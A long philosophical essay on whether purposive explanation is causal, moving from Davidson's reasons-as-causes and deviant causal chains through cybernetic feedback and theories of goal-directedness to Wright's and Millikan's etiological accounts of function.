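We have assumed so far that if the walker's thought of bread explains the walk, it does so by causing it. Some philosophers of action disagree. They think "the walker went out in order to buy bread" explains the walk by stating what it was directed at, without citing any cause, either in the future or in the walker's head. If they are right, the explanation can hold even though a future purchase cannot cause the walk.

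### Belief, desire and the act

The American philosopher C. J. Ducasse gave an early and clear version of the causal view in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, an article of the 1920s. He defined an act as purposive if the agent believes that it will have a certain result, wants that result, and performs the act because of this belief and desire together. The belief may be false, so the walker who found the shop shut still acted purposively.

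Ducasse arrived at this definition by asking what could explain an indispensable condition, the kind of condition on which Windelband had built his case. A plant, for example, will live only if there is moisture. The plant's later life cannot explain the moisture, because an explanation must name something sufficient to produce what it explains, and the plant's life only depends on the moisture. At this point, Ducasse wrote, the Devil whispers that somebody who wanted the plant to live, and knew what it needed, must have supplied the moisture.

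Sometimes a gardener did water the plant because it needed water. That explanation relies on a different law, roughly that people who want something are likely to bring about whatever they believe it depends on. The plant's need for water matters here only as something the gardener believes, so a gardener who mistakes a plastic fern for a real one is likely to water that too. If we have no evidence of a gardener, rain is a good hypothesis for how the plant got water.

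By Ducasse's test, a prospector who digs for gold acts purposively but a squirrel that stores nuts does not, because he assumed nobody would credit the squirrel with a belief about starving next winter. He allowed beliefs and desires to be described either as conscious states or as neural mechanisms, so a purposive act could also be a mechanical process of the right kind.

### Davidson's challenge

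Ducasse included causation in his definition but said little to defend it. By the middle of the century, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein thought including it was a mistake. They held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern that makes sense of it. In an example of A. I. Melden's, a driver raises his arm, and we understand what he is doing once we learn that he is approaching a turn and is signalling.

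Donald Davidson's reply, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that reasons make sense of actions. For him, a reason consists of a "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. A reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. If I flip a switch because I want light, and the light alerts a prowler I don't know about, then flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but my wish for light explains it only when it is described as flipping the switch.

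Davidson then pointed out that somebody can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The driver may know that he ought to signal and yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Everything in Melden's pattern is present, but the pattern does not explain why the arm went up. Or suppose the walker needs bread and also longs to get away from a talkative guest. Going to the shop would serve both purposes, but the walker goes only to escape the guest. According to Davidson, this is true because the wish to escape caused the walk and the wish for bread, though just as real, did not.

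One of several arguments Davidson's opponents gave against treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light is logically connected to turning it on. Davidson replied that causation holds between events, and that whether two events seem logically connected depends on how we describe them. For example, if A caused B, then the statement "the cause of B caused B" is true, though hardly informative.

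Another argument was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want bread go out for it. Davidson accepted that some law must cover each case, but denied that it must be stated in everyday terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Likewise, the laws that cover a walk to the shop may belong to physics or neurology and need not mention bread.

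Melden also feared that if a person's conduct has causes, that person is a helpless victim of whatever goes on inside them. But these causes are the person's own beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see why acting on them would make anyone a victim.

These replies answer objections to the causal view but don't prove it. Davidson argued for it on the ground that, without a satisfactory alternative, only a view of this kind promises to explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to". He thereby challenges anyone who rejects mental causes to say what else distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the reasons they merely had.

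### The climber who lets go

Davidson also raised the best-known difficulty for the causal view. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. The case meets all of Ducasse's conditions unless his talk of "performing" an act already excludes it, in which case his definition assumes what it was supposed to explain.

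Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, stresses that the gunman at least fired intentionally, whereas the climber performed no action at all.

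David Armstrong proposed that events must follow, at least roughly, the course of the agent's reasoning. The gunman expected the bullet to do the killing, so the proposal handles the case of the pigs fairly well. It is less clear how rough the match may be, since, as Keil says, hardly anything happens exactly as we plan it. The proposal does not help with the climber, because he had thought of getting rid of the weight by loosening his hold, and that is what happened. The match does not fail over what made his fingers move either, since few people plan that.

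Myles Brand required the mental state to set off the bodily process directly, so that an attack of nerves could not come between them. Keil objects that gaps between an intention and a movement are common and usually harmless, so Brand would have to specify what must not happen in them. John Searle wanted the intention to remain effective throughout the action, but a gunman's intention can no longer affect a bullet once it has left the gun.

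Others have hoped that science could help. Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to expect philosophers to describe how desires normally produce movements, since that is a matter for neurophysiology. Alfred Mele later suggested that the climber's nervousness deprives him of control over his hand in a way that physiologists might be able to identify. They may be able to, but Keil points out that somebody must first sort the actions from the mishaps, and we do that with words like "control", which the causal theory was meant to explain. Physiology doesn't help with the case of the pigs, because nothing was wrong with the gunman's nervous system.

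A more promising repair, which John Bishop and Christopher Peacocke developed in different versions, is to require that the movement depend on what the agent intends. If the climber had decided to let go only after counting to ten, his nerves would probably still have opened his hand at once. In an ordinary case of letting go, a different decision would have produced a different movement. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, similarly observes that the immediate cause of the climber's letting go is his awareness of what he is contemplating; being horrified at having a wish is different from acting on it.

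Keil sets aside the Bishop and Peacocke repair because it goes beyond Davidson's simple picture, in which one event causes another however we describe them. That seems a reason to improve the picture, since a theory of action ought to mention what a desire is *for* if that makes a difference to behaviour.

Davidson did not expect anyone to complete the definition. A full list of the conditions under which beliefs and desires always produce an intentional action would amount to a strict law connecting mind and behaviour, and he believed there are no such laws. Keil defends this pessimism, while *On deviant causal chains* (2009) holds that the causal theory needs no general criterion of deviance.

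The climber example refutes the claim that an action is just a movement caused by a suitable belief and desire, but not the claim that every action has such a cause. If the sun heats an iron railing and the railing burns my hand, I do not have sunburn, though the sun caused the burn. Sunburn must still be caused by the sun, even though it may be hard to define the right way for the sun to cause it.

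### "In order to" as a basic form of explanation

George Wilson, Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler think that philosophers cannot find the right kind of mental cause to solve the problem of the climber because explanations by purpose are not causal. This is a minority position, and in 2007 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the causal view as still dominant.

Wilson proposed that a person does something intentionally if and only if they do it in order to do something. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* points out that Davidson could accept this as an early stage of his own theory and go on to explain "in order to" by beliefs, desires and causes. Wilson's distinctive claim is that "in order to" cannot be explained this way. The climber presents no problem for Wilson, because the climber did not loosen his hold in order to do anything. That is correct, but we had already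 relied on this fact to recognise that the climber had not acted.

Schueler concentrates on the word "want". Someone who goes to a dull meeting out of duty may not want to go in any ordinary sense. We can stretch the word so that people want whatever they do on purpose, but then "they went because they wanted to" only repeats that they went on purpose. This is a fair warning about the word, but it is less damaging to Davidson's theory, which counts a sense of duty as a pro attitude in its own right. The thought that one ought to go is still a state of mind, and it may cause a person to go.

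Sehon defines a teleological explanation as one that cites a future state of affairs towards which the behaviour was directed, rather than an earlier cause. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, one of Sehon's main arguments is that if everyday explanations of behaviour were causal, we could reduce everyday psychology to physical science, which Sehon thinks we cannot do. But Davidson's hurricane example suggests that an explanation can be causal without being reducible, since a hurricane can cause a catastrophe even if no physicist could define "catastrophe" in the terms of physics. Stoutland also resists Sehon's inference. He thinks many everyday explanations of what people do are causal, though in a different sense from those of physics.

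### Directed at bread that nobody bought

If explaining an action by its purpose does not mean citing a cause, the objection that the goal comes too late to be a cause no longer applies. Saying that the walk was directed at a purchase does not imply that the purchase acted on the walk, just as calling something a letter to Vienna does not imply that Vienna acted on the letter. The goal also never has to exist, since a letter can be addressed to a house that nobody built. Ockham similarly allowed that people act for the sake of a health they may never have.

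Sehon's definition has to be read carefully here, because on the morning when the shop was shut there was no future purchase to cite. He can say that the explanation cites the outcome the walk was directed at, whether or not it comes about. But then his view does not support Windelband's, which requires an actual future result.

The writing on the envelope makes a letter a letter to Vienna, and it is there before the letter goes anywhere. Something must likewise have made the walk a walk for bread, and it cannot have been the purchase, which never took place. The objection from the future therefore returns as the question of what, at the time of the walk, made bread its goal, if the wish for bread did not do so by causing the walk.

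### Which purpose was the true one

Sehon has an answer to Davidson's challenge. According to a review of his book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, we identify a person's goal by asking whether the behaviour was an appropriate means to it, whether the goal had value for that person, and what they would have done in other circumstances. Buying bread and escaping the guest both pass the first two tests, so we need the third to distinguish them. We can ask whether the walker would still have gone out if the guest had left at dawn, or if there had been a loaf in the cupboard. We can also ask what the walker would do if the shop were shut, since someone who wants bread will probably try another shop, while someone who wants peace may just take a longer way home.

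These are good questions, and experimenters who study habit ask a version of them when they change the value of a reward. But someone who believes in mental causes can accept every answer and still ask why it is true. Mele gives the example of Al, who mows his lawn one morning. Al finds the time convenient, and he would also like to get back at a neighbour who recently woke him with her own mower. He acts on only one of these reasons. Mele asks what makes this so, if not that one reason helped cause the mowing and the other did not. Sehon can consistently reply that facts about purposes are basic and that the other circumstances are only evidence for them, but he would then be declining to answer Davidson's challenge.

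What a person would have done can also be misleading evidence. Perhaps the walker went for bread, but would have left at the same moment to escape the guest if there had been bread in the house. The walker would then have gone anyway, although bread was the goal. Believers in mental causes have to deal with reserve causes too, but they can at least identify the reserve cause as a desire that was ready to produce the walk and did not have to. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate, because the causal side has no causal account of deviance and the other side has difficulty with such imagined circumstances.

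Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, later defended a teleological account that explains an action by the value it is directed towards. This helps when only one outcome matters to the agent, but our walker values both bread and quiet. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, points out that such accounts still need to connect an agent's reasons to what the agent actually does, not only to what the agent ought to do.

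Mele offers another example against Wilson. Norm is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. Halfway up, Martians take control of his body. They prevent him from even trying to move, and use rays to move his limbs so skilfully that he notices nothing. They can read his mind and would hand back control if he changed his plan, so he would have turned back if he had come to believe that the hat was elsewhere. Norm's body continues up the ladder as it would have done without them, which is an appropriate way to reach the hat, and he values having it. Yet Norm is not climbing the ladder while the Martians are moving his body.

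Explaining why not is difficult without mentioning what moves his legs. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, another review of Sehon's book, published in Metapsychology, makes a similar objection. It argues that, in many cases, what actually caused an event settles whether it was an action and of what kind. Its example is the sentence "Scott dumps coffee on his laptop". If a muscle spasm jerked Scott's arm, he did not act, however much he hated the laptop.

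Norm's case is also difficult for causal theories, because his movements do depend on his intentions, by way of the Martians. The revision that handled the climber's case is therefore incomplete. A causal theorist could add that the route from intention to movement must not pass through someone else's decisions. This condition is at least of the right sort, since it concerns how the movement came about, though it may seem ad hoc.

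### Actions and things that merely happen

In *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, Huoranszki (2023) argues that only goal-directedness can distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. He rejects backward causation and accepts that ends may never come about. He holds that an action is a process an agent takes part in for the sake of some end, and that the directedness belongs to the process itself and does not require a prior idea of the end.

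Part of his case is that inner causes are neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose a neurologist is about to tap a patient's knee, and the patient, who knows what the test is for, hopes that his leg will rise. When it does, he has moved his leg and got what he wanted, but he has not acted intentionally. Raising the leg on purpose would have spoiled the test. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that wanting a movement and making it are enough for acting intentionally. It does not refute Davidson, because the tap caused the movement and the patient's hope did not.

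Huoranszki returns to Socrates to argue that inner causes are not necessary. Socrates stayed in Athens intentionally, although staying required no movement. Davidson can reply that Socrates himself says in the *Phaedo* that his judgment about what was best kept him there.

Huoranszki's deeper argument concerns acts of will. A person can will *to move a table*, which is already an action with an end, but cannot simply will that the table should move across the room, as a magician might. So an act of will cannot be what first gives behaviour its purpose, because we have to understand purposeful action to say what anyone wills. This seems right about the order in which we understand these things, but it leaves open what produces the behaviour. An architect's drawing may guide the builders even though we need the idea of a house to say what the drawing shows.

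Huoranszki's view has an advantage with animals. He doesn't find it credible that spiders and bees have desires and intentions, but he thinks they act for ends. On his account, a spider can try to spin a web without picturing one. Ducasse had to deny that the squirrel acts for a purpose, because it has no belief about winter.

Not everything that serves an end is an action. A runner sweats in order to cool down, but does not do so intentionally. Huoranszki answers that agents *try* to do what they do intentionally, where trying means doing everything one can in the circumstances for the sake of the end. He insists that trying need not involve any mental event. Without one, though, the definition also seems to fit the runner's overheated body, which does what it can to cool down. With people, we can cite a belief and a desire that helped to produce the movement. If spiders have goals but no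 ideas of them, something else must direct their movements towards a finished web, and we do not explain what that is by calling the process goal-directed.

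## Feedback: reaching a goal without an idea of it

A heater with a thermostat can bring a cold room to 20 degrees and keep it there, although no part of the heater has any idea of a warm room. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and heats the room if it is too cold. Engineers call this negative feedback. The device uses the effect of its last action to correct the next one. If something similar directs a spider's movements, the spider could finish its web without having any idea of the finished web.

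*The Things We Do* describes an ancient device of this kind, the water clock of Ktesibios, an inventor in Alexandria. The clock needed a steady flow of water, but water runs faster from a full vessel than from a nearly empty one. Ktesibios therefore kept the water in the vessel at a constant level, in much the same way as a modern toilet cistern does.

### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic attempt to explain purpose by feedback. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

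The essay classifies behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs, ignoring how the thing works inside. Behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a "final condition", in which the thing stands in a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, because although people make clocks for a purpose, the hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, since somebody can fire it at random, but the behaviour of a torpedo that seeks its target is.

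Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that responds, as it happens, to the difference between the present state and the final one. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before the snake could see that the frog had moved. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the snake example, unless seeing the frog before the strike is enough to meet that requirement.

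They saw the same process in people. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the purpose, not which muscles to contract. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, can sit still, but when they try to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light can miss it in the same way if each correction overshoots and requires a larger one in the opposite direction.

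They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had defined it to require a cause that comes after its effect. Without that requirement, scientists could study purpose in both machines and animals, and purpose would be compatible with determinism. They preferred to leave questions of causality aside, but the process they described consists of ordinary efficient causes, with each correction following an error.

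Their phrase "signals from the goal" can suggest that a future result sends signals to the present. A torpedo may pick up sound from a ship, which already exists. But the end, in the sense of a result, is that the torpedo hits the ship, and a collision that has not happened makes no sound. Their example of a cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be can mislead in the same way. The cat has to anticipate that place from the mouse's movements so far, and if the mouse doubles back, the mouse never gets there.

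### The heater step by step

Suppose that a room is at 12 degrees and the setting is 20. Every few minutes the heater supplies enough heat to close half the gap. The gap is 8 degrees, so the room warms by 4 degrees to 16. The gap is now 4, so the next step brings the room to 18, and the one after that to 19. If x is the present temperature, x' the temperature after the next step, g the setting, and k the share of the gap that each step closes, then

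x' = x + k(g − x).

Here k is 0.5. Everything on the right-hand side is available before the step begins. The symbol g stands for the heater's current setting, not the temperature that the room will have later.

We can see the difference by opening a window, so that the room loses 3 degrees at every step. The temperature now goes from 12 to 13, then to 13.5 and 13.75, and settles at 14, where the heater adds the same 3 degrees that the window lets out. The room never reaches 20, but the setting still affects where the temperature settles. If the setting had been 18, the room would have stayed at 12, because the heater would have added only the 3 degrees being lost.

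Richard Taylor, an American philosopher, wrote that "a thermostat controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature". The thermostat responds to one temperature and changes a later one, so no temperature causes the heating that produced it, and no effect comes before its cause. For example, a reading of 12 degrees causes the first burst of heat, which causes a reading of 16, which causes the second burst.

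Feedback also does not guarantee success. Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k, so the gap shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. If the unit could cool as well as heat and k were 2.5, a room at 12 degrees would go to 32, then to 2, then to 47. These widening swings resemble those of the patient's hand.

### Whether a setting is a small design

The heater's setting, like the thought of bread, comes before what it helps to bring about, and it corresponds to a temperature that the room does not have and may never reach. Feedback may therefore still involve designs, though very simple ones.

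Tugby reports that Frederick Adams, a defender of the feedback account, proposed in 1979 that a feedback system works from an internal representation of its target, and that in a thermostat this might be the position of the dial. The obvious objection is that a thermostat has no mind and cannot represent anything to itself, so calling the dial's position a representation is only a metaphor. Tugby adds that if representing something depends on having purposes, we cannot use representation to explain what purposes are.

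The dial stands for a temperature because of what its position does in the circuit. The number printed on it is there for the owner. Suppose the manufacturer printed the scale wrongly, so that the heater corrects towards 17 degrees when the dial reads 20. The owner's goal is a room at 20 degrees, but the dial's position represents 17. A present state of the device therefore stands in for a temperature that the room may not have. This is representation in a thin sense, but it is enough to explain why one setting gives a warmer room than another.

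However, the heater has nothing that corresponds to a walker's beliefs about what leads to what. If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake, the thermostat will switch that unit on whenever the room is too cold. With k at −0.5, the temperature will go from 12 to 8 and then to 2. A person who had turned on the wrong appliance would soon notice and try another. The setting stands in for the end, but the heater does not work out the means, because an engineer did that beforehand.

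Some feedback systems have no setting at all. A torpedo with a microphone on each side might follow a ship by turning towards the louder sound. We can describe it as reducing the difference between the two sounds to zero, but no part of it needs to store the number zero or the ship's position. An amoeba that follows a source of food may be similar. So feedback can bring a system to a result without a design, though it often uses something that resembles part of one.

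### Richard Taylor's criticism

Taylor attacked the 1943 essay in 1950. In their reply of the same year, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything in the essay. He rejected their criteria of purpose, their definition of behaviour, and even their statement that a system may reach a final condition. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* traces the debate to one contention, that talk of purpose was superfluous because ordinary efficient causes could explain all of Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples.

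Efficient causes can explain a torpedo's course. But knowing that the torpedo corrects its errors also lets us predict what it will do if the ship turns. We could not predict this from a complete list of the forces on the rudder during one attack.

Taylor also asked what the definition covers. A pendulum disturbed by wind swings back and eventually comes to rest at its lowest point, but few people would say that hanging straight down is its goal. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener were content to include things as simple as a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. They also held that a machine's goal is its own and not its maker's, since a weapon might pursue people its designer never meant it to kill.

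In their reply, they described a car pursuing a man and asked what difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical controls, rather than a driver, steered the car. It may make no difference to the man. But suppose the driver learns from a phone call that this is the wrong man, and brakes. The mechanical controls would do the same only if they could also receive and use that information. The two cars might have behaved identically until then, so we could not have discovered this difference by watching the chase.

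### Flexibility and persistence

Several philosophers of science tried to specify more exactly which behaviour we may interpret as goal-directed. In the 1940s and 1950s, R. B. Braithwaite proposed that such behaviour persists towards its goal under varying conditions. George Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed related accounts. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, separates two ideas that these accounts share. A system is flexible, or "plastic", with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon is flexible because it can reach its prey from many parts of a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves.

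Nagel made this more formal. Suppose a system with several parts is in state G, and a change in one part would take it out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards G if, over some range of such changes, the other parts change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. For example, cold air would lower a person's body temperature if nothing else happened, but shivering helps keep it at about 37 degrees.

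The definition may look circular, since we seem to need to know the goal before we can recognise persistence towards it. The American philosopher Morton Beckner, in the encyclopedia article *Teleology* (1967), answers that we can identify the goal and the persistence together. We guess at a goal from what an animal does, then change the conditions and see whether its behaviour still fits the guess.

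A more serious difficulty is that the definition, like the earlier one, includes too much. A river reaches the sea by going round obstacles, and a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom from any point on the side. Sommerhoff tried to exclude such cases with three conditions, which Beckner illustrates with a mechanism that keeps pointing at a moving target. First, the target's position and the mechanism's direction must be independent, so that either could have any value whatever the other was. Second, an earlier state, here the target's earlier position, must help to determine both. Third, it must do so in a way that leaves the mechanism pointing at the target. The river fails the first condition because the shape of the land fixes which way the water flows.

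Nagel's example of independence was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the connection between them is a special arrangement. A ball in a bowl lacks this independence because the laws of motion determine the force that returns it to the bottom from how far it has moved.

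Another response is to accept that the ball has a goal to a very small degree. Braithwaite and Nagel already held that flexibility and persistence come in degrees. The ball makes up for pushes within the bowl but not for being lifted out of it, while a homing missile copes with a much wider range of changes. This view avoids drawing an arbitrary line, but it ignores a difference that the independence condition captures. An engineer can get a different engine speed by replacing the governor's arms, but the ball has no separate part that keeps it on course.

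### The empty mousehole

These definitions work best when the goal comes about. In 1963 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out two problems that arise when it does not. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole that no mouse has used for months. No mouse is there to send the cat signals, and no series of events will lead from the crouching to a catch. If goal-directed behaviour has to reach its goal by various routes, the cat's behaviour has no goal. Richard Taylor had made a similar point in 1950. Both philosophers were raising the objection that the goal may never exist, this time against a theory that was supposed to avoid future causes.

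Scheffler's other problem is that the cat's behaviour fits more than one goal, since a cat might crouch in the same way to catch a bird as to catch a mouse. If a mouse had appeared and the cat had caught it, we would have had some reason to think that a mouse was its goal, but nothing appears. In Tugby's example, his baby son cries at night while his parents sleep. The boy may want milk, company or a cuddle, but nobody comes. If having a goal consists only in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits three goals equally well, it is not clear what would make one of them the real goal, as well as how we could find out which it is.

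With the heater set to 20 and the window open, the temperature went from 12 to 13, 13.5 and 13.75. A heater set to 14 in a room that loses no heat, also starting at 12, produces exactly the same temperatures, adding 1 degree, then 0.5, then 0.25. An observer with only a thermometer could not tell which heater was reaching its goal and which was failing to reach it.

The usual reply is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out, and the first room would have warmed towards 20 degrees if someone had shut the window. An investigator would settle the question the same way, and researchers have since devised formal measures for machines that work like this. A goal then consists in what a system would do as well as what it does, and the system need never reach it.

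Yet what an animal would do does not always match its goal. Another of Scheffler's examples is a dog, shut in a cave, that paws at the door. We might say its goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that goals can change at the last moment. The dog may feel freezing air when the door opens and decide to stay, although it had been trying to get out. We could say instead that the dog would leave if the door opened *and its goal did not change*, but that uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is. Tugby sees a close parallel with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in other circumstances.

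With a heater, we can avoid the circle. We can say that the room would warm to 20 degrees if someone shut the window and nobody touched the dial, and we can describe the dial without mentioning goals. We can also explain why by describing the sensor and the circuit. The reply therefore works, but only because we can look inside the heater and find a state to hold fixed. For the dog, we would need to know what in its brain corresponds to the dial. So a definition that was supposed to rely on behaviour alone also needs something like a setting.

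Even then there may be no exact answer. A cat that would pounce on a mouse, a vole or a small rat may just be waiting for something small that moves. We need not suppose that it has a more specific goal if it would behave the same way towards all three.

### Behaviour that the goal requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed instead that the connection with the goal lies in the present situation. He suggested that explanations by goals rely on a special kind of law. Under such a law, an animal behaves in a certain way because it and its surroundings are in a state in which that behaviour is required for the goal. For example, a chimpanzee climbs because there is fruit in the tree that it can get only by climbing.

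The condition holds now, although the goal may lie in the future. A glass may be fragile today even if nobody ever breaks it, and climbing may likewise be required to get the fruit even if a branch snaps and the chimpanzee never eats. We can also establish before the animal moves that climbing is required, so the law does not merely redescribe what happened. Taylor thus avoids all three parts of the objection from the future.

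"Required" means the same as Windelband's "indispensable", so one of the earlier difficulties returns. The walker could have cycled to the shop, so walking was not required for bread. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, instead bases his account on what would be enough to reach the goal. On his account, an animal's situation and physical make-up may be such that if it soon does A, it will reach G shortly afterwards. An animal has G as its goal if it reliably does whatever is within its physical powers and would bring it G.

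This allows for several means, but taken literally it predicts that the walker will take both roads to the shop, since either would lead to bread. Bennett says that he leaves out many complications, and this may be one of them. His version also has difficulty explaining the morning when the shop was shut, because the walker went for a walk even though it would not soon produce bread.

Bennett discusses the opposite case, in which an action would bring about the goal but the animal does not perform it. Whatever goal is proposed for an animal, someone could arrange to provide it only if the animal lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal then has to do this to reach the goal, but it will not do so unless something informs it of the arrangement. Bennett therefore revises the law so that the animal does A if it has the information that A would lead to G. He calls having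 such information "registration" and treats belief as one kind of registration.

This revision makes the cause the present state of the animal or device, rather than what the goal really requires. In Bennett's experiment, the requirement holds but isn't registered, and nothing happens. At the shut shop, the walker has false information that a walk will lead to bread, and takes the walk. Similarly, a lamp next to a heater's sensor keeps the heater off in a cold room, even though the room requires heat, and ice on the sensor turns it on in a warm room.

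Even so, "because it was required" might sometimes be a better explanation than a description of the mechanism. In 1967 the physiologist Denis Noble objected that Taylor's theory seemed to need differences in behaviour with no corresponding differences in the nervous system. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that Taylor accepted that each piece of behaviour may have its own nervous event. Taylor replied that the nervous events may still show no order that explains the behaviour, while the pieces of behaviour form an intelligible series. Noble answered that the dispute was then about concepts, not facts that an experiment could discover.

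That goes too far, because experiments can show whether a simpler pattern covers the same behaviour. Bennett imagines an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. If it makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain chemical smell, and this accounts for every escape, we should drop the explanation by a goal, because the smell and the movement explain as much in simpler terms. But we could also give the animal other signs of a leopard, and put it where that movement would not help. If it still does something suitable, at once or after some practice, the signs and movements may have nothing in common except that the signs indicate leopards and the movements lead away from them.

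An example from Sommerhoff suggests what such evidence looks like. A rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box will swim to the box if somebody floods the maze. Swimming uses the muscles differently from running, so the rat has learned more than a chain of muscular movements. It may still have learned only a series of left and right turns, without registering where they lead. To exclude that, we would have to block the usual route and see whether the rat found another.

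So "it was required" can be a good summary of many different causes, and sometimes the only manageable one, but it does not name a further cause. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, suggests how it might name one. He treats Charles Taylor's account, and Larry Wright's later revision of it, as an appeal to higher-order causation, in which one thing's tendency to cause another is itself a cause. On this view, the fact that walking to the shop leads to getting bread would help to cause the walk.

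The result of an action can help to cause later actions of the same kind, if such actions have had that result before. On any single morning, the result seems to play no part. A thermostat that an electrician has connected to a cooling unit switches it on in a cold room just as promptly as it would switch on a heater. Over a longer period, it is more plausible that the result matters, because the owner will have the wiring changed if the unit doesn't warm the room and would keep it if it did. Likewise, a walker who has often come home from a shop with bread has a reason to go back there.

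## Past results and present tendencies in place of a future end

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright defined goal-directed behaviour using the idea that past results help to cause present behaviour. According to Wright, an agent does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Tugby reports his similar definition of functions, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The word "because" rules out side effects. Walking to the shop tends to wear out shoes as well as bring home bread, but nobody walks there because it wears out shoes.

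### Why the wood thrush flies south

*The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) gives the claim that the wood thrush migrates in order to escape the winter as an example of the kind of sentence philosophers have wanted to remove from biology. When a thrush sets out in autumn, the winter has not happened yet, and a young bird has never seen one. On Wright's definition, the claim can still be true because of what happened to earlier thrushes.

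Suppose that long ago one thrush in ten inherited a tendency to leave in autumn. Half of the leavers lived to breed the next spring, but only a quarter of the stayers did, and the young behaved as their parents had. Leavers were twice as likely to survive, so the ratio of leavers to stayers doubled in each generation, from 1:9 to 2:9, then 4:9, and after ten generations 1,024:9. By then more than 99 per cent of thrushes left. If northern winters had been harmless, stayers would have survived as often as leavers, and nine thrushes in ten would still stay.

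Thrushes migrate today partly because earlier migrations saved earlier thrushes from the cold. To say that they migrate "for the sake of escaping the winter" is therefore to make a claim about those earlier migrations. Rewards can have a similar effect within one lifetime, since animals and people tend to repeat what has worked.

The example also requires that some thrushes stayed behind. Sandra Mitchell's dissertation, *"Why" Functions* (1987), holds that a thing's function explains why it is there if having the consequence that is its function is causally relevant to its presence. It can be relevant when the thing prevailed over alternatives because it had that consequence. If no thrush had ever stayed behind, escaping the winter might have been only a lucky benefit of a habit that thrushes had for some other reason.

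This account answers all three charges in the objection from the future. The earlier escapes did exist, they came before the present flight, and they do not depend on whether that flight succeeds. A thrush that drowns in a storm on the way was still flying south to escape the winter. The account also rules out many of the unwanted ends that Windelband's notion of indispensability allowed. The intellectual climate of Germany may have been indispensable to *Faust*, but it did not arise because earlier climates of the same kind had produced earlier *Fausts*.

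### Ancestors and accidents

Christopher Boorse, another American philosopher, gave a counterexample to Wright's definition. In it, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas. Wright's definition therefore implies, absurdly, that the function of the break is to release gas.

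Ruth Millikan avoids this result by making a thing's function depend on its ancestry. Roughly, a thing has a function if it descends from earlier things of its kind by copying, and if what those earlier things did helps explain why the copying continued. Hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and have young with hearts, so the function of a heart is to pump blood. The break in the hose has no function on this account because it is not a copy of anything.

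Her account also explains how something can fail to do what it is for. As Tugby points out, neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Unlike the spoon, the heart belongs to a line of organs that exists because its members pumped blood.

If functions depend on ancestors, first instances are a difficulty. Millikan imagined molecules coming together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would beat but have no function, and she accepted that the double would have no beliefs or intentions either. On her account, if a double of our walker put on a coat and set off for the shop, it would not be going for the sake of bread.

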